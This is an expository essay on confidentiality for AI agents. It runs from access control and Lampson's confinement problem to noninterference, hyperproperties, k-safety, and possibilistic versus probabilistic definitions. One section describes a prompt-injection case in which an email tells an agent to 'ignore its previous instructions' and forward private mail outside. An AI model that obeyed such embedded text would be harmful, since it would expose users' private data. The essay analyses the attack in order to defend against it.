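# Noninterference and other hyperproperties as confidentiality goals for AI systems

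## What a confidentiality claim says about an AI system

In computer security, confidentiality requires that secret information not reach people who have no right to it. Engineers have two broad ways to define this requirement precisely. Access control specifies which operations each user or program may perform, such as reading a file or sending a message, and checks every operation against those rules. Information-flow security considers what an outsider could learn from everything the system does. Its central property is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what the outsider sees. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, meaning a condition on the whole set of ways a system can behave. Researchers developed these ideas for operating systems and ordinary programs, long before there were AI assistants that read private mail and calendars and then write to other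 people.

### Runs, secrets and observers

One can describe any computer system, with or without AI, by its inputs, internal states and outputs. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) gives a compact version in which a user issues a command, one function determines the machine's next state, and another determines the output. An outside observer sees only the outputs, not the state. A single execution is called a run, and the sequence of states or events that records it is called a trace.

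A confidentiality claim divides the data in a run into high data, which are secret from the observer, and low data, which the observer is allowed to see. The division depends on the observer, since a salary can be high for a colleague and low for the payroll clerk. The claim also has to specify what reaches the observer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, do this for AI assistants. They assume that an attacker cannot see the queries sent to the language model or its replies, but can see the effects of some of the actions that follow. A web search may have such an effect, because it can show up in a site's visitor statistics. The same assistant might not satisfy the claim if the attacker could see more.

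A full confidentiality claim is that nothing in the outputs a given observer receives depends on the specified high data. It covers the whole system, meaning the model together with the software and tools around it.

### Permission to read and the confinement problem

The standard picture of access control is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave a row to each domain, roughly a program or user with its own powers, and a column to each object, such as a file, a terminal or a process. Each cell of this access matrix holds the domain's rights over the object, such as "read", "write" or "owner". When a domain tries to read a file, the file handler checks the cell and refuses if "read" is missing. In Lampson's example, domain 1 owns file 1 and has given domains 2 and 3 the right to read it. He also attached a "copy flag" to rights, so that a domain could lend a right to a half-debugged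 program without that program being able to pass it on.

The copy flag limits the spread of rights, but it doesn't stop information from spreading. Suppose domain 2 may read file 1 and write to a second file, which a stranger can open. Domain 2 reads a salary from file 1 and writes it to the second file. The matrix permits both operations, and the stranger can get the salary without accessing file 1.

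*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential input to a service, which is a program that somebody else owns. The service must be allowed to read the input to do its job, so the problem is to stop it from passing the input on to its owner. Lampson pointed out that a service that leaks generally leaves the customer no evidence, unlike one that computes wrong answers.

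Lampson then listed ways a service can leak data. It can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It can also vary its load on the machine to signal another program running at the same time through changes in performance. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

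The most instructive item on the list is the bill. The owner must receive a copy of it, and the service can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, by Lampson's estimate, but getting to zero takes more. His proposal was to let the customer determine the bill, working it out from specifications that the vendor publishes, much as a firm issues a purchase order. The bill is a message that the service has to send, to a recipient who is entitled to it, and its content can still vary with the secret. No entry in an access matrix rules that out. (Lampson did consider forbidding the service to call any other program whatsoever. He judged the rule sufficient, and quite impractical.)

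### Levels, labels and flows

At about the same time, Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical treatment of security at the MITRE Corporation. In the resulting model, every user has a clearance and every object a classification. As Rushby restates the rules, nobody may read an object classified above their clearance, and an untrusted program may not write to an object classified below the level at which it is currently working. The second rule, the \*-property (pronounced "star-property"), is meant to stop a malicious program from copying a secret into an object with a lower classification. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, exempted "trustworthy" programs from the \*-property, provided they were first shown not to commit the kind of compromise it guards against.

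These rules are coarse, which lets them stop the salary from reaching the stranger by checking one access at a time. Denning and Denning (1977) observe in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* that such a mechanism requires that every input be allowed to flow into every output, even when some outputs depend on only a few of the inputs. A program working at the secret level therefore cannot write an unclassified note, even one that contains nothing secret.

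In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) wrote that most access control governs immediate access to objects but ignores the paths information can take afterwards. Her model tracks the information itself, which flows from one class to another whenever data in the first affects the value of data in the second. Every piece of data has a label for its class, and the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound. Anything a program computes from data with two different labels gets their least upper bound as its label. For example, a figure derived from a "medical" record and a "financial" record carries both labels and may go only to places allowed to receive both. The smallest useful lattice has two labels, L for low and H for high. Information may flow from L to H but not from H to L. Costa and colleagues use this two-label lattice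 as their basic case for AI agents.

Denning also separated two ways in which a flow can happen. Let x be a high variable that holds either 0 or 1, and let y be a low variable that the observer reads when the program ends. An explicit flow copies the secret or computes with it:

```
y := 0
y := x
```

An implicit flow reveals the secret through which branch the program took. This example comes from Denning and Denning:

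```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

Both lines assign constants, which are low, and neither copies x, but y always equals x when the program ends. If x = 1, the program skips the second assignment and only stores the constant 1 in y. A trace of that run would show a test of x, but no step that moved secret information into y. The observer still learns x, because he knows the program and so knows that y would have been 0 in a run where x was 0.

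### Language model agents

An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as tool calls. Costa and colleagues describe the usual design, the agent loop. The program keeps a conversation history, which begins with the developer's standing instructions and the user's task. On each pass, it sends the entire history to the model as one string of text. The model returns either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call, which consists of a function name and its arguments. For example, it might request to read next week's calendar or send a particular email to a particular address. The program decides whether to carry out the request. If it does, it appends the result to the history and begins another pass.

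The model receives its history as one string that mixes private text with public text and the user's words with those of strangers, and any part of it can influence any later action. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which text from outside acts as an instruction. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, the agent reads and sends mail, both of which the user had permitted. A stranger then receives the user's private mail, much as the service's owner could receive a customer's data in Lampson's problem.

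If the program labels the malicious email as untrusted, it can refuse to send anything to an outside address while that email is in the history. But an agent can also leak without an attack. Costa and colleagues note that models misread what a user wants or make needless tool calls, with similar consequences. And whenever a model picks one permitted action over another, anything in the history may have influenced the choice. That would be an implicit flow, even though no "if" statement in the program text marks it.

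### The scheduling assistant and its two runs

A small example in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) isolates the difficulty. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and allows it to share which calendar slots are free or busy, but not why a slot is busy. The observer is whoever receives the proposal, in this case the user's colleagues. A deliberate, specified release of private information is a declassification. Here the user declassifies the free/busy times from a private calendar, while the reasons remain high.

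Two runs of the assistant go as follows.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | a time for a team meeting | the same |
| Free and busy slots | as in the calendar | the same |
| Reason for one busy slot | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Actions | read the calendar, work out the free slots, send a proposal | the same |
| Permission check | passes every action | passes every action |
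| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Slots 10 and 11 are both free. The user asked for a proposal, and the proposal does not mention an interview in either run. Run B alone is hard to fault, because an assistant that offered slot 11 whatever the calendar entries were about would produce the same run and reveal nothing about the reasons. Comparing run B with run A shows that the offer changes with the reason even though the request and the free/busy times are the same. A colleague who knew that the assistant did this, and received slot 11, could work out that the busy slot was the interview. The assistant behaves like the second of the two-line programs above, with "offer slot 10" as the default and the reason as the variable it tests.

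Tightening the permissions helps little. Forbidding slot 11 would be odd, since it is a good time for a meeting. Under the rules of Bell and LaPadula, an untrusted assistant working at the level of the reasons could send the colleagues nothing, which would protect the reasons but leave the meeting unscheduled. A trusted assistant would be exempt from that restriction. The user could instead withhold the reasons from the assistant, so that it writes its proposal from the free/busy times alone. This removes the proposal's dependence on the reasons, but as Pandey and colleagues point out, it also gives up whatever use the reasons would have had.

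A confidentiality claim also does not depend on motive. Pandey et al. allow that the dependence might be a benign way of breaking ties, an adversarial choice or the result of an injected instruction, but the colleague who sees slot 11 learns the same thing in each case.

What does matter is whether the reason explains the difference between the two offers. If the assistant is deterministic, and the request, the free/busy times and everything else that could affect the offer are the same in both runs, then the pair settles the question. Language models, however, usually pick their words by random sampling, and the same assistant given the same calendar twice may offer slot 10 and then slot 11. Let p be the probability that it offers slot 10 when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and q the probability that it does so when the slot is an interview, with no other slot ever on offer. The assistant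 keeps the reason secret if p = q. The chance that one run of each kind gives two different offers is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

When p = ½, this probability is ½ for every value of q. A single pair of runs therefore differs half the time both for an assistant that tosses a fair coin regardless of the reason (q = ½), which leaks nothing, and for one that never offers slot 10 when there is an interview (q = 0), which leaks a good deal.

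Telling the two assistants apart requires repeated runs. Both would offer slot 10 in about half the runs with an ordinary meeting, but in the runs with an interview, the first would offer it about half the time and the second never would. For agents that sample, Pandey and colleagues therefore state the requirement as statistical independence. Once the request and the free/busy times are fixed, the probability of each possible offer must be the same whatever the reasons are. They add that no finite number of runs can establish this with certainty for every possible agent, because for any sample, there is an agent that leaks and an agent that doesn't that would produce almost identical samples.

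## Why access control constrains single runs and noninterference compares runs

Both runs of the scheduling assistant passed every permission check, and only comparing them revealed the leak. A stricter check on each run could have stopped that assistant, for instance by allowing it to offer only the earliest free slot. But no check on single runs allows every system that keeps a secret while excluding every system that leaks it. The proof needs only four short traces and a few definitions.

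### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists first classified requirements on runs for programs in which several processes work at once. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his first example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The requirement that the first process never puts a message into a full buffer is a safety property. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually finishes, given correct input. He treated them separately because they need quite different methods of proof.

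Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined both ideas exactly. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states, or trace, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A trace property is a set of traces, and a program satisfies it when every trace the program can produce belongs to the set. One can therefore check each trace without knowing anything about the others.

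A trace property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning, or prefix, that no trace in P shares. This prefix is the "bad thing". It occurs at an identifiable point in the run, and the run cannot satisfy P whatever the program does afterwards. P is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be continued into a trace in P. For example, the rule that every request eventually gets a response is a liveness property. However long a user has waited, the response may still come, so no finite prefix violates the rule.

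Alpern and Schneider also proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction is simple. Given a trace property P, let S contain the traces whose every prefix has some continuation in P, and let L contain the traces in P together with all traces outside S. Then S is a safety property, and the traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and so in L. Safety and liveness together therefore cover every requirement on individual runs.

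### Access control as a safety property

Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, put access control and noninterference into one framework. An expanded text with the same title, Clarkson and Schneider (2009), appeared in a journal as Clarkson and Schneider (2010). They write access control as the following set of traces, where t[i] is state number i of the trace t, counting from 0:

```
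AC = { t : for every i ≥ 1,
           rightsReq(t[i]) ⊆ acm(t[i−1])[subj(t[i]), obj(t[i])] }
```

Here subj(t[i]) is the user or program that requested the operation leading to state t[i], obj(t[i]) is the object involved, and rightsReq(t[i]) is the set of rights the operation requires. acm(t[i−1]) is the access matrix just before the operation, and the square brackets after it pick out one cell. A trace belongs to AC if, at every step, the requester already held all the rights the operation required. The matrix may change during a run as owners grant and withdraw rights. Because the formula uses the earlier matrix, a program cannot justify a read with a right it acquires in the same step.

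In Lampson's example, domains 2 and 3 may read file 1. Suppose a domain 4, whose cell for that file is empty, reads it at step 7. The states t[0] to t[7] then form a bad prefix, because nothing later in the run can make the condition hold for i = 7, even if the owner grants domain 4 the right at step 8. Access control is therefore a safety property, and those eight states are enough to prove the violation, without reference to any other run.

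A rule about single runs can also depend on the order of events. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. The bad prefix ends with the network write. Such a rule would stop an agent from reading a private file and then mailing out its contents. It would also stop the agent from mailing anything else after opening a file, including text it had written beforehand. A trace property like this can prevent a leak, but it also excludes many harmless runs.

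### Requirements on whole systems

Clarkson and Schneider model a system as a non-empty set T of infinite traces, each representing one run. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it when every trace in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its full set of traces, and the system satisfies it when T ∈ H.

The distinction arises outside security too. A service contract might require a mean response time below one second in each run, which is a trace property. It might instead require a mean below one second over all runs. A run with very slow responses may then be acceptable if such runs are rare, so judging one run requires information about the others. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gives another example, in which any two terminating runs that start with different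 values of x must end with different values of y. A code needs this property if it is to be decoded later. The requirement is almost the opposite of noninterference, since the output must vary with the input, but it is also a relation between runs.

For secrecy, the simplest example is observational determinism. It requires that runs that start low-equivalent stay low-equivalent:

```
OD = { T : for all t and t′ in T,
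           if t[0] and t′[0] are low-equivalent,
           then t and t′ are low-equivalent }
```

The scheduling assistant that Pandey and colleagues describe violates observational determinism (OD) because its runs A and B start in low-equivalent states but end in different offers.

The definition also depends on when two traces count as looking the same. Clarkson and Schneider adopt a version from Zdancewic and Myers that ignores immediate repetitions of a state and treats two traces as equivalent if one looks like the beginning of the other. Under the first rule, the observer cannot tell how long the program stayed in one state. Under the second, a program can satisfy the definition even if it stops making visible progress for some secrets and continues for others. Security researchers call such a definition termination-insensitive because it allows a program to leak information through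 whether it finishes.

The 2008 text gives a variant for systems that receive inputs while running. If two traces have the same first j − 1 low events, then their next low events must either both be inputs or be the same output. The inputs may differ because they come from outside the system, but the system must not produce different low outputs until a low input has differed.

### Four traces that separate the two

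Consider a system with one secret bit h and one output bit l. It starts with h in memory and nothing visible, and then outputs l. We can write each trace as a pair (h, l), with the final state repeating for ever. There are four possible traces: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). All starting states look alike to the observer, so observational determinism requires every trace of the system to have the same l. There are four deterministic programs that accept either value of h:

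| Program | Traces | In OD? |
|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | yes |
| Always output 1 | (0,1), (1,1) | yes |
| Output h | (0,0), (1,1) | no |
| Output the opposite of h | (0,1), (1,0) | no |

Observational determinism is not a trace property. If it were, there would be a set P of traces such that a system satisfies observational determinism exactly when all its traces are in P. A system whose only trace is (0,0) satisfies it, since there is no second trace that could differ, so (0,0) must be in P. The same argument puts (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in P. P then contains every possible trace, so every system would satisfy observational determinism. But the system {(0,0), (1,1)} violates it, because its output reveals the secret.

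The proof doesn't need a system with a single trace, which might seem artificial because it never receives the other value of the secret. The two constant programs ignore h, so they have to pass, and together they produce all four traces. The program that outputs h shares (0,0) with the first and (1,1) with the second. Each of its runs is therefore also a run of a program that leaks nothing, so inspecting its runs one by one cannot reveal the leak.

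This version of the proof applies to observational determinism and to any other requirement that allows the two constant programs but excludes the program that outputs h. A requirement that didn't do both could hardly be called noninterference.

Every trace property can be expressed as a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider define the lift of a trace property P, written [P], as the set of all subsets of P. A system belongs to [P] exactly when all its traces are in P, so P and [P] express the same policy. If two systems belong to [P], then so does the system that has all the traces of both. Observational determinism does not have this feature, so it is not the lift of any trace property. A program that always outputs 0 satisfies it, and so does one that always outputs 1, but a system with the traces of both does not, because it can output either value.

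That combined system might be a program that ignores h and tosses a coin, which would reveal nothing about h. Observational determinism still rejects this program, but some other definitions, such as generalized noninterference, allow it.

Some policies cannot be expressed as sets of traces and need sets of sets of traces, or hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider argue that a third level, sets of hyperproperties, would add nothing. Suppose someone states a policy as a set of hyperproperties, with any rule for satisfying it. Each system is a set of traces and either satisfies the policy or does not. The systems that satisfy it therefore form a hyperproperty that expresses the same policy.

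### How many runs a violation takes

When a run violates a safety property, some finite prefix of that run is enough to establish the violation. Clarkson and Schneider generalize this by imagining an observer who can watch a system for a while, reset it and watch again. At any moment, the observer has a finite set of finite traces. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, if every system that violates it can produce a set of this kind that establishes the violation. Any system that can produce the same set also violates the hyperproperty, whatever other runs it has and however the observed runs continue.

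Two traces are enough to show that a system violates observational determinism. The bad thing is a pair of finite traces that start low-equivalent and then visibly diverge. Neither more output nor more runs can undo the divergence. Removing runs cannot create a bad pair, and more generally it cannot make a system violate any safety hyperproperty. This matters to programmers because refining a loose specification into a definite program removes runs.

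A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k traces. The 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the lifts of ordinary safety properties, so access control, which is a safety property, is 1-safety. Observational determinism is 2-safety but not 1-safety, because a single trace never violates it.

Some requirements can only be checked by comparing more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that stores a secret by splitting it into k shares, where anybody who has all k can reconstruct the secret. The system must never output all k shares, even spread over different runs. Suppose k = 3 and the secret is the bit 1. The system could pick two shares at random, say 0 and 1, and choose the third so that the number of ones is odd when the secret is 1 and even when it is 0, which makes the third share 0 here. Any two shares are compatible with either value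 of the secret.

Now suppose each run outputs one share, and the shares stay the same from run to run. If run 1 outputs the first share, run 2 the second and run 3 the third, the system has violated the requirement. Comparing transcripts two at a time would never reveal the violation, because each pair could have come from an acceptable system that only ever outputs the two shares in that pair. The requirement is therefore 3-safety but not 2-safety.

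The same construction works for every k. Clarkson and Schneider also combine all these requirements into one: for every k, a system that splits a secret into k shares must not output all of them. (They print the combination as a union, but the requirement as stated is an intersection, since the system has to meet every requirement.) Each violation still has a finite bad thing, so the combined requirement is hypersafety. But the number of runs needed to show a violation grows without limit as the number of shares grows, so the combined requirement is not k-safety for any fixed k.

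Hyperliveness is the counterpart of liveness. A hyperproperty is hyperliveness if, for any finite set of finite traces, some system that satisfies it could have produced them. The service contract with a mean over all runs is an example, because whatever delays a customer has recorded, the system may have another run with enough quick responses to bring the mean below one second. A limit on the longest response time is not hyperliveness, because one slow response violates it permanently. Generalized noninterference is hyperliveness because it requires certain other runs to exist, and an observer who has not yet seen them cannot rule them out.

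Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty, just as every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a medical records system that must keep records confidential and eventually tell patients whenever somebody has accessed their records. If confidentiality means observational determinism, keeping records confidential is a safety hyperproperty and notifying patients is a liveness property.

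Noninterference can have both safety and liveness aspects. A stricter form, for programs that either finish with an output or run for ever, requires that the secret not affect whether the program finishes. If two runs that start low-equivalent finish with different outputs, the violation is final, so this form is not hyperliveness. If one run finishes and the other runs for ever, no finite observation proves the violation, because the second run could still finish with the same output. This form is therefore not hypersafety either.

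### Would a better log help?

Perhaps noninterference fails to be a trace property only because the traces in the four-trace proof record so little. Engineers can log much more, such as every instruction that a program executes, or every prompt, model reply and tool call of an agent.

Compare two programs, with x secret and y visible at the end:

```
Program 1:   y := 1
             if x = 0 then y := 0

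Program 2:   y := 1
             if x = 0 then y := 1
```

The first program is Denning and Denning's example of an implicit flow. The second always ends with y = 1, so it reveals nothing about x. When x = 1, a complete log of the executed steps is the same for both. The programs differ in an assignment that neither carried out, which would appear only in the log of a run with x = 0. Similarly, even a complete transcript of the scheduling assistant's run B does not contain the slot the assistant would have offered if the busy slot had been an ordinary meeting.

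A single trace can record both runs. Clarkson and Schneider define the product of a system S with itself, whose states are pairs of states of S and whose traces are pairs of traces of S running side by side. For the one-bit system, a trace of the product has two secrets, h and h′, and two outputs, l and l′. Observational determinism of S becomes the requirement that l = l′ in every trace of the product. This is an ordinary safety property, and the pair (0,0), (1,1) violates it. Clarkson and Schneider also prove, more generally, that for every k-safety hyperproperty of S, there is a safety property of the k-fold product that holds exactly when S satisfies the hyperproperty.

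This construction, known as self-composition, is very useful for proofs. But the safety property belongs to the product, which Lamport and Schneider call a "derived system", and not to S itself. For an assistant in use, building that system would mean running a second copy on a calendar with a different reason in it, because the assistant's own log covers only one calendar. Lamport and Schneider also mention an earlier proof of observational determinism for a model of a commercial system. That proof had to add an auxiliary variable to the model to record the execution history, and using copies of the system makes that variable unnecessary.

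A last version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, puts the whole text of the program into every state. The theory allows this because it leaves the contents of a state open. Clarkson and Schneider themselves suggest that, to represent a system that makes random choices, a state could record the probability of moving from it to every other state. With the program text included, the trace (0,0) of the program that always outputs 0 differs from the trace (0,0) of the program that outputs h, so the four-trace proof fails. Provided that every run of a system carries the same accurate text, we can define P as the set of traces whose text is that of a noninterfering program, and noninterference becomes a trace property.

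Deciding whether a given text belongs to P still requires a comparison, though, because somebody has to work out what the program would output for other secrets. The text alone determines the answer, so the events in the run are irrelevant. Similarly, an agent's log could include every weight of its language model and every line of the surrounding software. The log would then contain everything needed to find out what the assistant does with another calendar, but somebody would still have to run the assistant on that calendar or prove what it would do.

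## How noninterference has been defined, from deterministic to random systems

Comparing runs requires a rule for which runs to compare and what must match. A rule that works for a machine whose inputs determine every output no longer works when scheduling or chance can also change what the machine does, so computer scientists have proposed several rules.

### Deleting the high user's commands

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the original definition of noninterference. It models a system as a machine with a set of users, a set of commands and a fixed starting state. One function gives the next state after a user issues a command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. A security policy is a list of assertions that one group of users does not interfere with another.

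Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it. Let purge(w, G) be the same sequence without the commands of group G, and let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Then G does not interfere with a group G′ if

```
view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w, G))
           for every sequence w and every user u in G′
```

An example machine has a high user H and a low user L. Every command creates a file, and each user sees the number of their newest file. The machine can number all files from one shared counter or keep a separate counter for each user.

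| | L sees after the commands L, H, L | L sees after L, L |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counter | 3 | 2 |
| Separate counters | 2 | 2 |

The machine with the shared counter fails. L never opens H's file, but can tell from the jump from 1 to 3 that H created one. So the definition protects the fact that H did something, as well as the content of what H did. The machine with separate counters passes for every possible sequence, because L always sees the number of L's own commands, and deleting H's commands does not change that number. The definition also requires any two sequences that differ only in H's commands to look the same to L, because deleting those commands leaves the same sequence.

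An assertion can also cover only some commands. Goguen and Meseguer's example is the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these do not interfere with user u, and F did not exist at the start, the machine will always report to u that F does not exist, whatever anyone has done with those commands.

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, lists the model's assumptions: the starting state contains nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only from outputs. The first assumption is important because a machine that starts with a salary in memory and shows it to everybody still satisfies the definition, since deleting commands does not delete the salary. An assistant's calendar usually has entries before the run begins. To apply the definition to it, one has to either treat those entries as commands that a high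 user issued earlier or compare runs from different starting states, as observational determinism does.

### Release through a named component

Some systems have to pass secrets on, but only by a particular route. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, uses the example of a device that encrypts network messages. Unencrypted messages arrive on its "Red" side. A unit called Crypto encrypts the message bodies, while the headers go through a Bypass because network switches have to read them. The "Black" side recombines them and sends them out. Rushby calls this policy intransitive because Red may influence Crypto and Bypass, and these may influence Black, but Red must not influence Black directly.

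The original definition can't express this policy. If Red must not interfere with Black, then deleting everything Red did must leave Black's view unchanged, so Black could never send a message that depends on Red's input. If Red may interfere with Black, then Red may also send it plain text directly. Goguen and Meseguer had proposed a way to handle intransitive policies, but it was incorrect, and Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory one. They delete a command only if no permitted chain of later commands could have passed its effects to the observer.

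Rushby illustrates this with a machine that has four users, U, V, W and X, and three registers, u, v and x, all starting at 0. U's command sets u to 1, and V's sets v to 2. W's command stores u + v in x, and X's outputs x. U and V may influence W, and W may influence X, but U and V may not influence X directly. In a faulty variant, X's command outputs u + v whether or not W has run its command.

| Commands | Output of the correct machine | Output of the faulty machine |
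|---|---|---|
| U, W, X | 1 | 1 |
| W, U, X | 0 | 1 |
| W, X | 0 | 0 |

The original definition deletes U's command from both longer sequences, which leaves W, X. It therefore rejects the correct machine, whose output changes from 1 to 0 when U's command is deleted from U, W, X. Haigh and Young's definition keeps U's command in that sequence, because W acted afterwards and could pass the information on. It deletes the command only from W, U, X, where nobody acted between U and X. The correct machine outputs 0 with or without the command and passes, while the faulty machine's output changes from 1 to 0 and it fails.

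For transitive policies, Rushby proves that the two definitions agree, and that these policies are exactly the ones that clearances and classifications can express.

An intransitive policy restricts the route information takes, but not what information is sent along it. The device would still satisfy the policy if Crypto forwarded the plain text unchanged. Rushby treats specifying what such components must do as a separate problem. Still, this is an improvement on exempting a "trustworthy" program from the rules, as Bell did. Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to leave any subsystem unrestricted, and wanted a precise policy for each one. In the scheduling example, the user could require that information from the private calendar reach colleagues only through a small filter that outputs free and busy times. Someone would then have to check the filter, but not everything else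 the assistant does.

### Systems with several possible outcomes

In the definitions so far, the commands determine what each user sees. In a nondeterministic system, the same commands can lead to different outputs, so it no longer makes sense to equate two views. Observational determinism avoids the problem by forbidding any visible variation between runs that start low-equivalent. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons to allow some variation. A scheduler may run processes in a different order each time without any influence from secrets, and a designer who doesn't know the exact probabilities of several outcomes may want to specify only that each is possible.

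In the 1980s, Sutherland proposed nondeducibility, which requires that a low observer can never use what he sees to rule out any possible high behaviour. Definitions of this kind are called possibilistic because they consider which runs can happen but not how often. McLean objects in *Security Models and Information Flow* that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing rather than information flow. The condition is symmetric, because if a low view rules out some high behaviour, that behaviour also rules out the low view. Suppose a high user reads a notice posted by a low user, which every policy in this field allows. Anyone who knows the notice can then deduce something about what the high user saw. If "high behaviour" includes what high users see, nondeducibility forbids this harmless flow.

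McCullough's generalized noninterference considers only high inputs. Clarkson and Schneider state it in a form that comes from McLean:

```
GNI = { T : for all t1 and t2 in T, there is a t3 in T
            with the high inputs of t1 and the low events of t2 }
```

In this form, it amounts to nondeducibility with the high inputs as the secret. The systems in the earlier example receive a secret bit h and output a bit l, with traces written (h, l). A program that ignores h and tosses a coin has all four traces, so it passes because any secret can occur with any output. A program that outputs h has only the traces (0,0) and (1,1). It fails because combining the input of (0,0) with the output of (1,1) gives (0,1), which the program cannot produce.

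The definitions differ in how one can prove that a system satisfies them. Goguen and Meseguer's definition, like observational determinism, is 2-safety if only deterministic machines are compared. Two finite runs with the same low inputs and different low outputs are enough to refute it. Generalized noninterference is hyperliveness, and Clarkson and Schneider prove the same for every possibilistic policy that works by adding runs to a set until the set meets the requirement, including nondeducibility.

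Self-composition, which compares two copies of a system, works for the 2-safety definitions, but generalized noninterference also requires a third run for every pair of runs, and the prover has to construct it. This is easy for the coin-tossing program, where the third run takes its secret from t1 and its coin toss from t2. In a larger system, the prover may have to make a similar choice for every scheduling decision. The usual methods of self-composition cover only requirements of the form "for all runs". Lamport and Schneider extend them to requirements of the form "for all runs, there is a run" by letting the conclusion of the theorem contain further copies of the system. They work in TLA, a logic whose tools engineers already use to check industrial designs, and apply the method to two small systems that satisfy generalized noninterference.

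### Secure parts in an insecure whole

Engineers would like to verify a large system by verifying its parts separately. McCullough found that this can fail for generalized noninterference, because two systems that each satisfy it can form a combined system that violates it.

Two one-bit components are enough to show how. The symbol ⊕ denotes the operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

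- Component A receives a secret h from a high user and a bit b from component B. It chooses a bit a freely, sends it to B, and shows the low observer h ⊕ a ⊕ b.
- Component B receives a from A. It chooses b freely, sends it to A, and shows the low observer a ⊕ b.

The bits a and b are high, so the observer sees neither. A alone satisfies generalized noninterference because, whatever h and b are, one value of a produces the output 0 and the other produces 1. B alone also satisfies it because, for either value of a, b can be chosen to produce either output.

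Once A and B are connected, their outputs are h ⊕ a ⊕ b and a ⊕ b. These are equal when h = 0 and different when h = 1, so an observer who sees both learns the secret with certainty. The separate proofs are correct, but each relies on a free choice that could compensate for a change in the secret. In the combined system, changing either a or b changes both outputs, so neither choice can restore A's output without also changing B's.

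An AI agent also combines parts, such as a model, a memory and several tools, that pass private data back and forth. Proving possibilistic noninterference for each part would not prove it for the whole agent.

### The refinement problem

Possibilistic definitions can also fail when programmers refine a loose specification into a program, because refinement removes runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of the secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whether h is 0 or 1, so the system has all four traces (h, l), like the coin-tossing program, and satisfies generalized noninterference.

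Now suppose a programmer implements this specification with a program that always outputs h. By the usual standard the implementation is correct, because the specification allows each of its runs. But its only traces are (0,0) and (1,1), so its output always reveals the secret. The specification was secure only because it also allowed runs in which the output differed from h, and a correct implementation can omit those runs.

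Observational determinism, which refinement preserves, would have ruled out the specification. Refinement may not preserve generalized noninterference, because removing t3 can leave t1 and t2 without the run the definition requires. A designer who uses a possibilistic definition therefore has to check the finished program again or use only refinement steps known to preserve the property.

### Equal probabilities

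Suppose the system picks one of its three options at random, each with probability ⅓, instead of leaving the choice to a programmer. Its output then equals h two thirds of the time. Every output is still possible with every secret, but an observer who guesses that h equals the output will be right more often than one who guesses at random.

Probabilistic noninterference, which Clarkson and Schneider trace to Gray's work, closes this gap. It requires that any two low-equivalent starting states give every sequence of low events the same probability:

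```
Pr(low events | s1) = Pr(low events | s2)
           for all low-equivalent starting states s1 and s2
           and every finite sequence of low events
```

The two tests can give very different results for a system that outputs the secret bit with probability 0.9 and its opposite with probability 0.1.

| Secret | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
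| h = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

No entry is zero, so all four traces are possible and the system satisfies generalized noninterference. It fails the probabilistic test because the rows differ. An observer who considers both secrets equally likely and then sees a 1 should be 90% confident that h = 1. If the observer runs the system three times on the same secret and takes the majority output, he will be right about 97% of the time. The system would still pass the possibilistic test if it output the opposite bit only once in a billion runs.

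Possibilistic definitions are unsuitable for a language model that samples its output. At each step, the model gives every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so any reply can follow any prompt unless the software discards unlikely tokens. A model that recited the user's password in nearly every reply could therefore satisfy generalized noninterference, because it could have produced the same text with a different password in the prompt. The refinement problem also arises in practice. Operators can set the sampling "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token, so a model that answers with the secret bit 90% of the time would then do so every time.

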